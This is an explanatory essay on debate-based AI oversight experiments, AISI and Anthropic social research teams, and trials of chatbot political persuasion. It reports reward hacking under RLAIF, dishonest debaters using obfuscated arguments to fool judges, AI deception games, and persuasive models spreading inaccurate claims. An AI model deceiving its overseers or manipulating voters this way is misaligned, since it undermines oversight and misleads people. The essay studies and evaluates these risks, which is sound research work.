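In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and Irving ran debates between people. At first they planned to show transcripts to large numbers of paid online workers and compare their accuracy statistically, but the workers tended to rush. Cleverer and more motivated judges could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, but they still didn't reliably reach the right answer.

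The team then aimed for judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes, a target that was harder to meet but quicker to check. From then on most participants were insiders, and whenever a dishonest debater found a way to win, the team changed the rules and tried again. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but confuse most people. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

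Dishonest debaters often won by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or steering the debate away from the weak part of their case. Barnes and colleagues responded with a fixed structure in which each round deals with one disputed claim, as in the prime number example.

This made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the dishonest debater said that "its displacement increases" when the air escapes. That is true of the ice alone but false of the ice and air together, and the debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was challenged. The team addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy hasn't seen the later arguments, so it can't tailor its answer to them. An AI model is easy to copy, but for human debaters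 the team suggested using a partner who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

The team found no remedy for another kind of dishonest argument, one whose mistake the honest debater can't find. In a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes, Barnes played both sides and used a principle from fluid mechanics to defend the answer she thought was wrong. She was fairly sure the argument contained a mistake but couldn't find it, so she had no reply as the honest debater. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the problem of obfuscated arguments and described how to construct them.

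Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and that neither side can settle. The argument is then:

(1) A is true.
(2) If A is true, F is true.

Since F is false, exactly one of these lines is false. If A is true, the mistake is in line 2, and if A is false, it is in line 1. The honest debater can be certain that there is a mistake without having any idea where it is. The dishonest debater then defends each line in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. After k rounds of splitting there are 2ᵏ small statements, of which one is false. An honest debater who has to guess which branch to challenge at every split will reach the false statement with probability

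(1/2)ᵏ

which is 1 in 1,024 for ten rounds. In all the other cases the debate ends on a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

The judge can't solve this by ruling against every long argument, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano drew up two partial honest arguments about physics problems. Each had around 30 parts when less than half of it was filled in, and the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a part for the honest side to win. A dishonest opponent can always say that such an argument must contain a mistake somewhere.

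As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying. This is good evidence that a skilled debater can use the trick on many questions, but it doesn't show how often the trick would fool a judge. The discussion under their post also makes clear that no one had systematically asked other experts to look for the mistakes.

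The result undermined the reason for running the experiments. The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search properly, or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. They believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them. For example, an experienced physicist may be rightly confident in an answer because of a feel for similar problems, but unable to turn that feel into steps a layperson can check.

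Better rules for human debates would not have removed this limit. Barnes and Christiano therefore turned to studying when one can trust what a model has learned from data without checking it step by step, which they thought was "probably better investigated through ML experiments or theoretical research". This is a well-documented case of research on people changing a research plan, but it had no recorded effect on any company's or government's assessment of a particular model. Irving and Askell had said in advance that a negative result would be valuable because it would leave more time to try something else.

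### Later tests with human judges

Researchers at New York University continued with an easier task. They used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw it only briefly or not at all.

The first results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. Some also saw excerpts that a writer had chosen to support each of two answers, and others saw the excerpts and a written argument for each answer. Workers who saw the excerpts without the arguments were the most accurate.

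In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested whether adding rebuttals would make the arguments more helpful. They also raised the time limit to five minutes and kept only the better half of 32 judges. Under the ordinary rules, these judges answered 72.2% of questions correctly after reading arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% with neither, a difference that was not statistically significant.

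*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported the first clearly positive result. The 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debating team. Judges saw none of the story except short quotations that the debaters chose and a computer verified. They could ask questions and decide when to stop. For comparison, the researchers held sessions with a single expert, or "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

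Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 20 percentage points, and the true uncertainty may be larger because the same few people took part repeatedly. When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference. Dishonest GPT-4 consultants fooled the judge only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for dishonest human consultants, so there was less for an opponent to expose.

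Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used better AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model picked the most persuasive. Their 21 human judges, selected from 30 recruits, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a consultant and 60% with no help. AI judges scored 76%, 54% and 48%. In further tests with an AI judge, accuracy went up as the debaters became more persuasive and down as the consultants did. This fits the idea that opposing arguments keep persuasive debaters from misleading the judge. Surprisingly, human judges did no better when they could ask the debaters questions.

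Differences in experimental design help reconcile the positive and negative results. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a baseline in which judges saw no arguments, and their judges could look things up in the story. In the two later experiments, judges depended entirely on experts, and the main comparison was with a single expert who lied half the time. The later experiments show that consulting an untrustworthy expert is safer when a second expert can object, but they don't show that debate works better than examining the evidence oneself.

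They are also a weak test of obfuscated arguments, because an honest debater can search an entire short story and a verified quotation can settle many disputes. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right.

### Debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly study debates in which AI models both argue and judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to show that training models to win debates makes the judge more accurate. Earlier, Khan and colleagues had only selected the best arguments from models not trained to debate.

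*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers, then compared debate with ordinary training on mathematics problems with known solutions. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge scores the model's answers. When the researchers trained a single model to get high scores from the judge, its scores kept rising, but its share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, which Irving and Askell had feared would happen with fallible human judges. With debate, the scores and the share of correct answers rose together.

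The threshold that Irving and Askell guessed at also seems to exist, at least for AI judges. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested pairs of models on code, logic and mathematics, with the stronger model debating and the weaker one judging. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that level when judging debates by Opus 4.6, and so was Gemini 3 Flash when judging debates by Gemini 3.1 Pro. These results don't show where human judges would fall.

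Theorists have meanwhile returned to the problem of obfuscated arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes how an AI system may reach an answer by a short route of its own, while the same reasoning, written in steps a person can judge, would be too long for even the AI to write out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) summarises the problem as a dishonest debater using a strategy that takes little computation but forces the honest opponent to do far more.

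The main reply is prover-estimator debate, a set of rules from 2025. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is, and the prover then chooses an estimate to dispute. An honest estimator who suspects a mistake but can't find it can lower the estimates a little. If the prover also can't find the mistake, the prover has no good way to show that a particular estimate is wrong. Under certain assumptions, the honest debater can win without doing much more computation than the opponent.

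One of those assumptions is stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An argument with 1,000 independent steps that must all be correct is not stable, because lowering the estimate for each step from 100% to 99.9% lowers the probability that the whole argument is right from 100% to about 37%. Barnes and Christiano were worried about long arguments of this kind, so the new rules narrow the problem without removing it. In the first full test with trained language models, Guan and Hou (2026) carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but *When Debate Fails* reports that the incentives still went wrong in practice.

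### Was there a job for social scientists?

Vael Gates, a computational cognitive scientist who had run an experiment with thousands of participants, was close to the ideal candidate for the work Irving and Askell described. After several years of looking for a way to contribute, Gates argued in *Social scientists interested in AI safety should consider doing direct technical AI safety research* that people had read too much into the title of Irving and Askell's paper. In Gates's view, the paper described a role for perhaps two new people a year at most, who would need a quantitative doctorate and programming skills. An applicant for a similar job at DeepMind told Gates that the early interviews covered neural networks, coding and algorithms, but not research with people. The work also didn't appeal to Gates, who had gone into psychology to understand how people work and felt that copying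 an AI experiment as closely as possible with human participants wasn't really about that.

Some readers replied that Gates had confused the number of jobs with the amount of useful work, since vacancies reflect what employers have decided to fund. One reader who had worked on AI safety projects for the British government said the sociologists on those projects had been "massively useful". These replies don't really contradict Gates, who was writing about a particular kind of experiment, while the sociologists were helping with law and policy. Government institutes and AI companies have since hired social scientists for a wider range of work than the 2019 paper proposed.

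A more serious objection is that language models soon made the plan unnecessary. Irving and Askell wanted people to stand in for AI debaters because natural-language debate was "well beyond" the systems of the time. Four years later, Michael and colleagues could use GPT-4 as a debater, and researchers can now study how AI systems argue without recruiting university debaters.

Irving and Askell expected AI systems to eventually replace the human debaters. They answered the worry that the technology would move on by writing, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." This holds up fairly well for judges. AI judges are cheap and fast, but they were 12 percentage points less accurate than people in Khan and colleagues' debates, and it would be risky to assume that they make the same mistakes as people. A developer who wanted to argue that debate had made a system safe would have to show that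 dishonest debaters can't win with obfuscated arguments and that the human judgements behind the training reliably reward correct answers. Showing the second requires data from people.

The experiments so far have hardly tested the biases that first concerned Irving and Askell. Judges of the science fiction debates had no opinion about the answer beforehand. Irving and Askell had suggested building on a well-known study in which economists answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs, gave otherwise identical applicants either White-sounding or African American-sounding names, and found that the name affected the chance of a reply. Irving and Askell wanted to know whether a short debate about each applicant would make judges discriminate less or give them better excuses for discriminating. None of the experiments with human judges described here tested this.

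## How the UK AI Security Institute and AI companies organise mixed teams

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 appeal for social scientists, is now chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Its research director, Christopher Summerfield, is a cognitive neuroscientist. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. In October the British government pledged AISI another £120 million, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times. Few other organisations can afford experiments with tens of thousands of participants.

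### Two teams that study people

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, covers six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could also help someone make a weapon), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last two are closest to social science, but other teams also planned studies of people. The cyber team, for example, wanted to give hacking tasks to people with little skill and compare those who had an AI model with those who had only the internet.

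The Human Influence team studies how AI systems change what people believe, feel and do. Gausen (2025), a researcher on the team, said in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that nearly 100,000 people had taken part in its trials by December 2025. About 77,000 of them were in a study of persuasion, 3,500 talked to chatbots over a month in a study of relationships with AI, and 16,000 played games of deception. The team has also studied whether people follow personal advice from chatbots.

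In one deception game the team designed, a "detective" chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive, and an AI system can take either part. In the trials Gausen described, players had an incentive to withhold information from their partner if the partner was an AI, but the AI systems still got secrets out of people better than humans did. A game lets researchers study deception without harming anybody, but someone who gives away a secret in a game may guard a bank password more carefully.

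Gausen ranks five ways of measuring influence by how much work they take. The easiest is checking whether a model refuses a request to manipulate somebody, and the next is testing it in conversation with a simulated user. Most evaluators use these two because they can repeat them regularly. The harder methods are, in order, red teaming by experts, monitoring real conversations and running randomised trials. The team prefers trials because persuasion depends on who reads an argument, what that person already believed and how long the conversation lasts.

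Researchers can use some of what they learn from people in automated tests. In June 2026 the team released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose what they are when users ask. The AI Security Institute based it on how real users ask the question, in five languages and in both text and speech.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) started the Societal Resilience team in 2025 to track what happens as businesses, public services and individuals adopt AI. *Navigating the uncharted*, which AISI published that summer, sets out the team's four priorities. One is critical overreliance, which means depending on AI for decisions about systems such as energy grids, where a wrong answer could cause an accident or a widespread failure. Another is emotional dependence among users of companions and other humanlike chatbots, especially young people. The other two are fraud and other crime, and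 the danger that AI agents trading in the same markets could set off a crash.

These priorities seem to have shifted. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* still listed critical overreliance among the team's core topics. By June 2026 the institute was advertising for a team with a very similar remit, called Societal Impacts. The risks it listed were crime, loss of trust in information, harm to psychological wellbeing and malicious social engineering, but not overreliance. AISI may have dropped the topic or simply shortened the text. The advertisements are useful evidence of what it wants from its staff, but poor evidence of why the list changed.

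### Whom the institute hires

*Research Assistant*, the AI Security Institute's advertisement for a six-month post in Human Influence, closed in June 2026. Applicants needed experience of planning and running experiments on people, which the early interviews for the DeepMind job that Vael Gates described had not covered. They also needed a relevant degree, strong programming skills in Python or R, knowledge of how developers train and evaluate leading AI models, and a strong grasp of advanced statistics such as multilevel models.

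Multilevel models deal with a problem that arises when the same person supplies several measurements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 people each rate 20 conversations. Half of the people talk to a flattering chatbot and half to a neutral one. That makes 10,000 ratings, but some people rate everything highly, so 20 ratings from one person contain less information than one rating from each of 20 people. A simple multilevel model allows for this:

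yᵢⱼ = a + bTⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is person j's rating of conversation i, and Tⱼ is 1 if that person uses the flattering chatbot and 0 otherwise. The average rating for the neutral chatbot is a. The researchers want to estimate b, the effect of flattery. The term uⱼ is person j's general tendency to rate high or low, and eᵢⱼ is whatever else varies between conversations.

Write n for the total number of ratings, m for the number per person, and ρ for the share of the variation within each group that comes from differences between people. For estimating b, the ratings are worth only

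n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, the 10,000 ratings are worth about 1,490. A researcher who treated them all as independent would report a standard error too small by a factor of about 2.6, and might announce an effect that was only chance. A month-long trial in which each participant talks to a chatbot many times produces data of this kind.

The AI Security Institute's job advert *Research Engineer*, for the Societal Impacts team, puts more emphasis on programming. Applicants had to be able to write Python code that others could maintain and extend, and to have worked in data engineering, machine learning or web development. Experience of designing experiments with people and a specialism in a field such as political science, economics or criminology were desirable but not essential. One sample project was to build a study in which several people and several AI systems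 talk and play a game together. Another was to collect and analyse publicly available AI agents. A psychologist who can't program would depend on colleagues for every change to the software for such studies.

In an earlier advertisement, for a *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist* in April 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) sought people who could analyse large datasets on AI use and present the results to senior decision makers. AISI did not ask for experience of interviewing or fieldwork in any of these three advertisements, although its research agenda lists interviews, case studies and field observation among the Societal Resilience team's methods. On this evidence, AISI mostly recruits social scientists who work with numbers, and an anthropologist who could explain why nurses ignore an AI warning would have struggled to meet the requirements.

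The research assistant's pay was £65,000 to £75,000, made up of a basic salary of £37,150 and a technical allowance, which AISI justifies by the AI expertise the job requires. Pay for posts below senior leadership reaches £145,000, and many of the institute's staff have turned down far larger offers from AI companies.

### Resources and outside partners

AISI offers its researchers computing power, support staff, money for large trials and access to several leading models before release. They may also publish and work with people outside AISI. The persuasion study, for instance, had co-authors at several universities and appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

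The institute also pays outsiders to do research that its own staff cannot. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes 20 projects, announced in April 2025, with grants of up to £200,000 each. More than 300 groups had applied. Over 150 external reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice.

Several of the winning projects needed social research. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London received a grant to study how workplaces can counter risks from AI. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham received one to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, joined researchers from Southampton and Queensland in a project on AI models that can work out where somebody took a photograph. Other grants went to purely technical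 work, such as keeping data confidential while a model processes it.

A later programme, the Challenge Fund, offered the same maximum and included societal resilience among its topics. AISI also funded research at Trinity College Dublin on the design of AI companions, according to the university's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant*. By May 2026 the institute's programmes were no longer taking applications, as a copy of its grants page on Granted AI shows.

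### From a finding to a minister or a developer

AISI can pass a finding to officials and national security agencies, build it into standards it develops with other governments, or take it directly to the company whose model it tested. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gives AISI unusually direct access to the prime minister. The Societal Resilience team had the specific task of giving the government risk assessments. When the team announced this work, it did not name the departments that would receive the assessments or any decision that had followed from one.

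How findings reach developers is better documented, at least for red teaming. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, told the New York Times that his team shares the weaknesses it finds and that companies try to fix them and report back. The team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Human Influence also committed to telling developers and officials how far AI systems can persuade and deceive. Developers can do less with these findings than with those of a red team, which can give them instructions that defeat a safeguard and then try the same instructions after the repair. A trial might show that a chatbot changed the opinions of one reader in ten, but some of those readers may have had good reasons to change their minds. The company would first have to decide which part of the effect is harmful, and then run another trial to find out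 whether its remedy worked.

Human trials are also hard to finish before a model's release. In April 2026 AISI published its findings on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced the model. A study that follows people for a month could not finish that quickly. It can still inform decisions about later models, provided those models affect people in much the same way.

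In February 2026 AISI reported a pilot study of how much AI models help workers with common tasks. It worked on the study with the government's new Future of Work Unit from the start. This makes it much more likely that somebody in government read the results, though it doesn't show what they did with them.

The rest of the route is hard to follow from outside. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. It has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell it how they train their leading models. Even its access to those models is not guaranteed. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* cited a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The following month,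 LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that lobbying by the British AI minister had reversed a White House ban on British access to the latest American models.

### Anthropic's Societal Impacts team

Anthropic has its own team for questions like these. The team had nine members, out of more than 2,000 employees at the company, when Hayden Field profiled it for The Verge in December 2025 (*It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*). Deep Ganguli, who built the team, had been research director of Stanford University's AI institute. He told Field that his job was to find "inconvenient truths" about AI that companies have incentives not to publicise.

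In March 2026 Anthropic merged the team with its economists and its Frontier Red Team to form the Anthropic Institute, an internal research group of machine-learning engineers, economists and social scientists. It launched with about 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark runs it.

The team previously had only loose contact with senior management. According to Znews' *Nhóm 9 làm việc 'không ai dám' với AI*, a Vietnamese account of the Verge profile, Ganguli rarely spoke directly to Dario Amodei, the chief executive. Amodei once sent a message suggesting research on the economic effects of AI without knowing that the team was already discussing it. Now that a founder leads the team, its findings may reach senior management more easily.

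The team's great advantage is its data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The team built a tool called Clio, now Anthropic Insights, that has Claude read a large sample of conversations and answer the researchers' questions about each one. The tool groups similar answers, drops groups with too few users and shows the researchers only a description and a count for each remaining group, so no researcher reads the conversations.

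Two staff members, Miles McCain and Alex Tamkin, used the tool to check Anthropic's safety monitoring and found a network of automated accounts producing spam that the company's filters had missed. Anthropic improved its detection of such abuse as a result, and McCain and Tamkin published the finding so that other companies could look for the same weakness. Their method was closer to fraud detection than to psychology. The team also helped build regular tests of whether Claude would assist with election abuse, and the company's safeguards staff used the results to set their priorities.

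Usage data show what people do with Claude but not what they think about it or what happens to them afterwards. To learn some of this, Anthropic uses an automated interviewer, which has questioned almost 81,000 people in 159 countries. The company says these interviews helped shape how it builds Claude, but that statement is too general to show that they changed a risk assessment.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ethics review

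Field found no direct counterpart to Ganguli's team at OpenAI, Meta or Anthropic's other large competitors. Google DeepMind and Microsoft employ researchers who study the social side of AI, but organise them differently. At Google DeepMind, ethicists and social scientists work on particular risks such as manipulation, which the company's safety framework now covers. Microsoft's group, where Wallach and most of her co-authors work, specialises in measurement. Such a group can improve a risk assessment by improving the test, without seeing any user conversations.

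Google DeepMind signed a new research agreement with AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft began a collaboration with it in May 2026 that includes research on societal resilience. Neither company has described the size of its social research groups or their access to usage data as openly as Anthropic has, so ranking the three would be guesswork.

A company that experiments on people also needs somebody to protect the participants. Universities leave this to ethics boards, like the one that reviewed Heiding's phishing trials at Harvard. A board typically asks what participants will know beforehand, what could harm them, and whether they can withdraw. US federal rules require such a review mainly for government-funded research and trials of medical products, so a company that funds its own chatbot experiment can often choose whether to have one. Google DeepMind has an internal board, the Human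 Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, that reviews its studies with participants.

An internal board can examine confidential plans and unreleased models that a company might refuse to show outsiders. But the company also set up the board that reviews its study. Even a strict board protects only the participants, and its approval doesn't oblige the company to publish an awkward result.

Usage data raise a separate problem of consent. Before people agree to an interview, Anthropic tells them how it will use their answers. Somebody who asks Claude about a divorce hasn't volunteered for any particular study, and may never learn that the conversation was part of one. Anthropic protects these users mainly by keeping researchers away from the conversations themselves, and adds a legal and privacy review.

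### Working inside or outside

Academics can run many experiments with little help from AI companies. Czybik and colleagues ran their large phishing trial without any company's help, and anyone can test a chatbot that is already on the market. Academics are also free to publish whatever they find. But outsiders can't test unreleased models without permission, and they have only two sources of data on how people use AI. They can read the companies' own analyses, which cover the questions the companies chose, or use public collections of conversations such as WildChat, which contain more casual and creative use than is typical.

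Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that year in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies of Claude usage. Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review the work only for accuracy, user privacy, company secrets and information that would help people misuse Claude, and had no right to block unwelcome conclusions.

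The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such tasks themselves. Users set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's answers instead of copying them. These findings are useful for assessing overreliance, and a laboratory experiment could not have produced them.

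The figures depend, however, on Claude's judgement of what counts as consequential. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which researchers ask about every user's attitude to running. Claude will then supply an attitude even for somebody who only wanted book recommendations, perhaps by concluding that the person prefers to sit still. Questions about problems are especially risky, because if Claude has to name a fault in every conversation, it will find one, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong.

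Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, and some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had spoiled them. That may well have been the right decision, but the Oxford researchers couldn't check it against the conversations.

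The pilot was less independent in other ways. Anthropic chose groups it already knew, paid for the analysis and decided which results to release. Besides the Oxford question, it withheld or edited 1.8% to 3.3% of the categories in each study, mostly those describing how users had got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a reason each time and later published the data they had received. The sample left out business customers, so it can't show how companies rely on Claude. Anthropic found the process slow and expensive and hasn't yet decided how far to expand it.

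A study that needs private usage data or an unreleased model usually has to be done inside or with a developer. Government researchers have some of the same access without a product to sell, but they depend on the companies' goodwill and may have to keep results secret. In both settings, the hardest bias to detect comes from studies that are never published. Medical researchers address this by publicly registering trials before they begin, so that others can notice if the results never appear. AI companies and AISI could do the same for their human studies, delaying the release of any details that would help an attacker.

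## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

AISI and its university partners have already registered their main experiments on political persuasion in this way.

The experiments tested two fears about chatbots in politics. The first was that AI models would become more persuasive as developers trained them with more computing power, just as they had become better at many other tasks, and that whoever controlled the largest models would gain more and more influence over public opinion. The second was microtargeting, which means tailoring a message to the person who receives it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that the work of profiling people and writing something different for each of them used to limit campaigns, and that language models may soon remove this limit.

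*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported two early studies on controversial issues in the United States. Neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

### How the 2025 experiments measured persuasion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) report three much larger experiments, run in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Their total of 76,977 participants is the sum of the three experiments, so it may count some people more than once. The participants, recruited and paid through the research website Prolific, talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues in areas such as immigration, taxation and healthcare.

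Each participant rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged typed messages with a model that had instructions to win them over to that position. They had to stay for two exchanges and could continue for up to ten. Afterwards they rated their agreement again. People in a control group gave the same ratings but had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is

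effect = average final rating with persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average rating of 50, and the control group ends at 51 and the persuaded group at 61. The persuaded group rose by 11 percentage points, but the effect is 10 because ratings rose by one point even without persuasion. The researchers also adjust for each person's first rating, which makes the estimate more precise.

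An average effect of 10 points could come from everyone moving 10 points, or from one person in five moving 50 points and the rest not moving, so it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

The paper's best-known figures are relative. It reports that training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%. The 27% compares an effect of 8.34 points, from models told only to be as persuasive as they could, with 10.60 points from models told to use facts and evidence:

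(10.60 − 8.34) / 8.34 = 0.27

The 51% fits the largest gain from training, where a small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9. Both percentages are correct, but they describe gains of two or three points on a 100-point scale. A reader who saw only "51% more persuasive" could easily imagine a much larger effect.

### Size, training and personal data

Larger models were more persuasive. Across all the models, the effect rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the computing power used in training:

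predicted effect = a + 1.59 × log₁₀(computing power)

Here a is a constant, and each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). If this trend continues, a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the largest models of the time would gain about 3.2 points.

Changes in how a company trains its model can affect persuasion more than the model's size does. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.76 points and the August 2024 version by 8.62, although outsiders believe the two are the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, which are probably much larger. Among models that companies had finished training in their own ways, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion. They estimated that each tenfold increase in size added 0.32 points, with an interval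 from −1.18 to 1.85. Companies don't publish the size of these models, so the researchers used outside estimates.

They also trained models specifically to persuade, and one method worked. They trained a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased persuasion by an average of 2.32 points for two open Llama models and about 0.6 points for commercial models. Training the Llama models to imitate 9,270 successful conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

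With the reward model choosing its replies, the smaller Llama model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o. Someone working from a laptop would need a different reward model and thousands of conversations with recorded changes of opinion to train it on.

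Tailoring made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Some models received the participant's first rating and written explanation. Others were also given the person's age, gender, education, party and political knowledge, or used a reward model trained on such details. On average, personal data added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point. This is strong evidence that a short profile doesn't make a chatbot far more persuasive, but weaker evidence about tailoring in general, because even a model without a profile could respond to the participant's replies. A campaign might also have richer data, such as years of a person's messages.

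Chatting with GPT-4o was 2.94 points more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and the difference was 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

### More claims and more mistakes

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different instructions, including several based on theories of persuasion. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before arguing, also did worse.

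The researchers then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger changes of opinion, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional change. The correlation between claims and persuasion was 0.76, but its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is very uncertain from these data alone.

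A search-enabled version of GPT-4o checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them as more accurate than not. Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their scores agreed closely with the AI's. Claims were less accurate when the models were more persuasive. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, which combined the best model, training and instructions, opinions moved by 15.9 points and almost 30% of claims were inaccurate.

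The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In one test, researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, and it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How do AI models persuade?*, suggests that a model that has to produce many claims may run out of solid facts and start using weaker ones. The false claims would still be harmful, because a voter who has absorbed 20 claims, six of them false, is misinformed whichever ones persuaded them.

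### Debaters and canvassers against AI

The 2025 experiments had no human persuaders, so they could not show whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a skilled campaigner communicating by text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. A website connected each participant to a human persuader or an AI model without telling them which. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

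The researchers sought skilled opponents from three groups. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and kept the best 87 who accepted. They recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who voted on which issues to argue and could win up to £1,000. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. Half of these canvassers had held roughly 10,000 or more conversations in their careers.

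| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues 7 days in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

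AI also persuaded more people to change sides. Among participants who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. In the experiments with online workers and debaters, no individual scored above the AI average.

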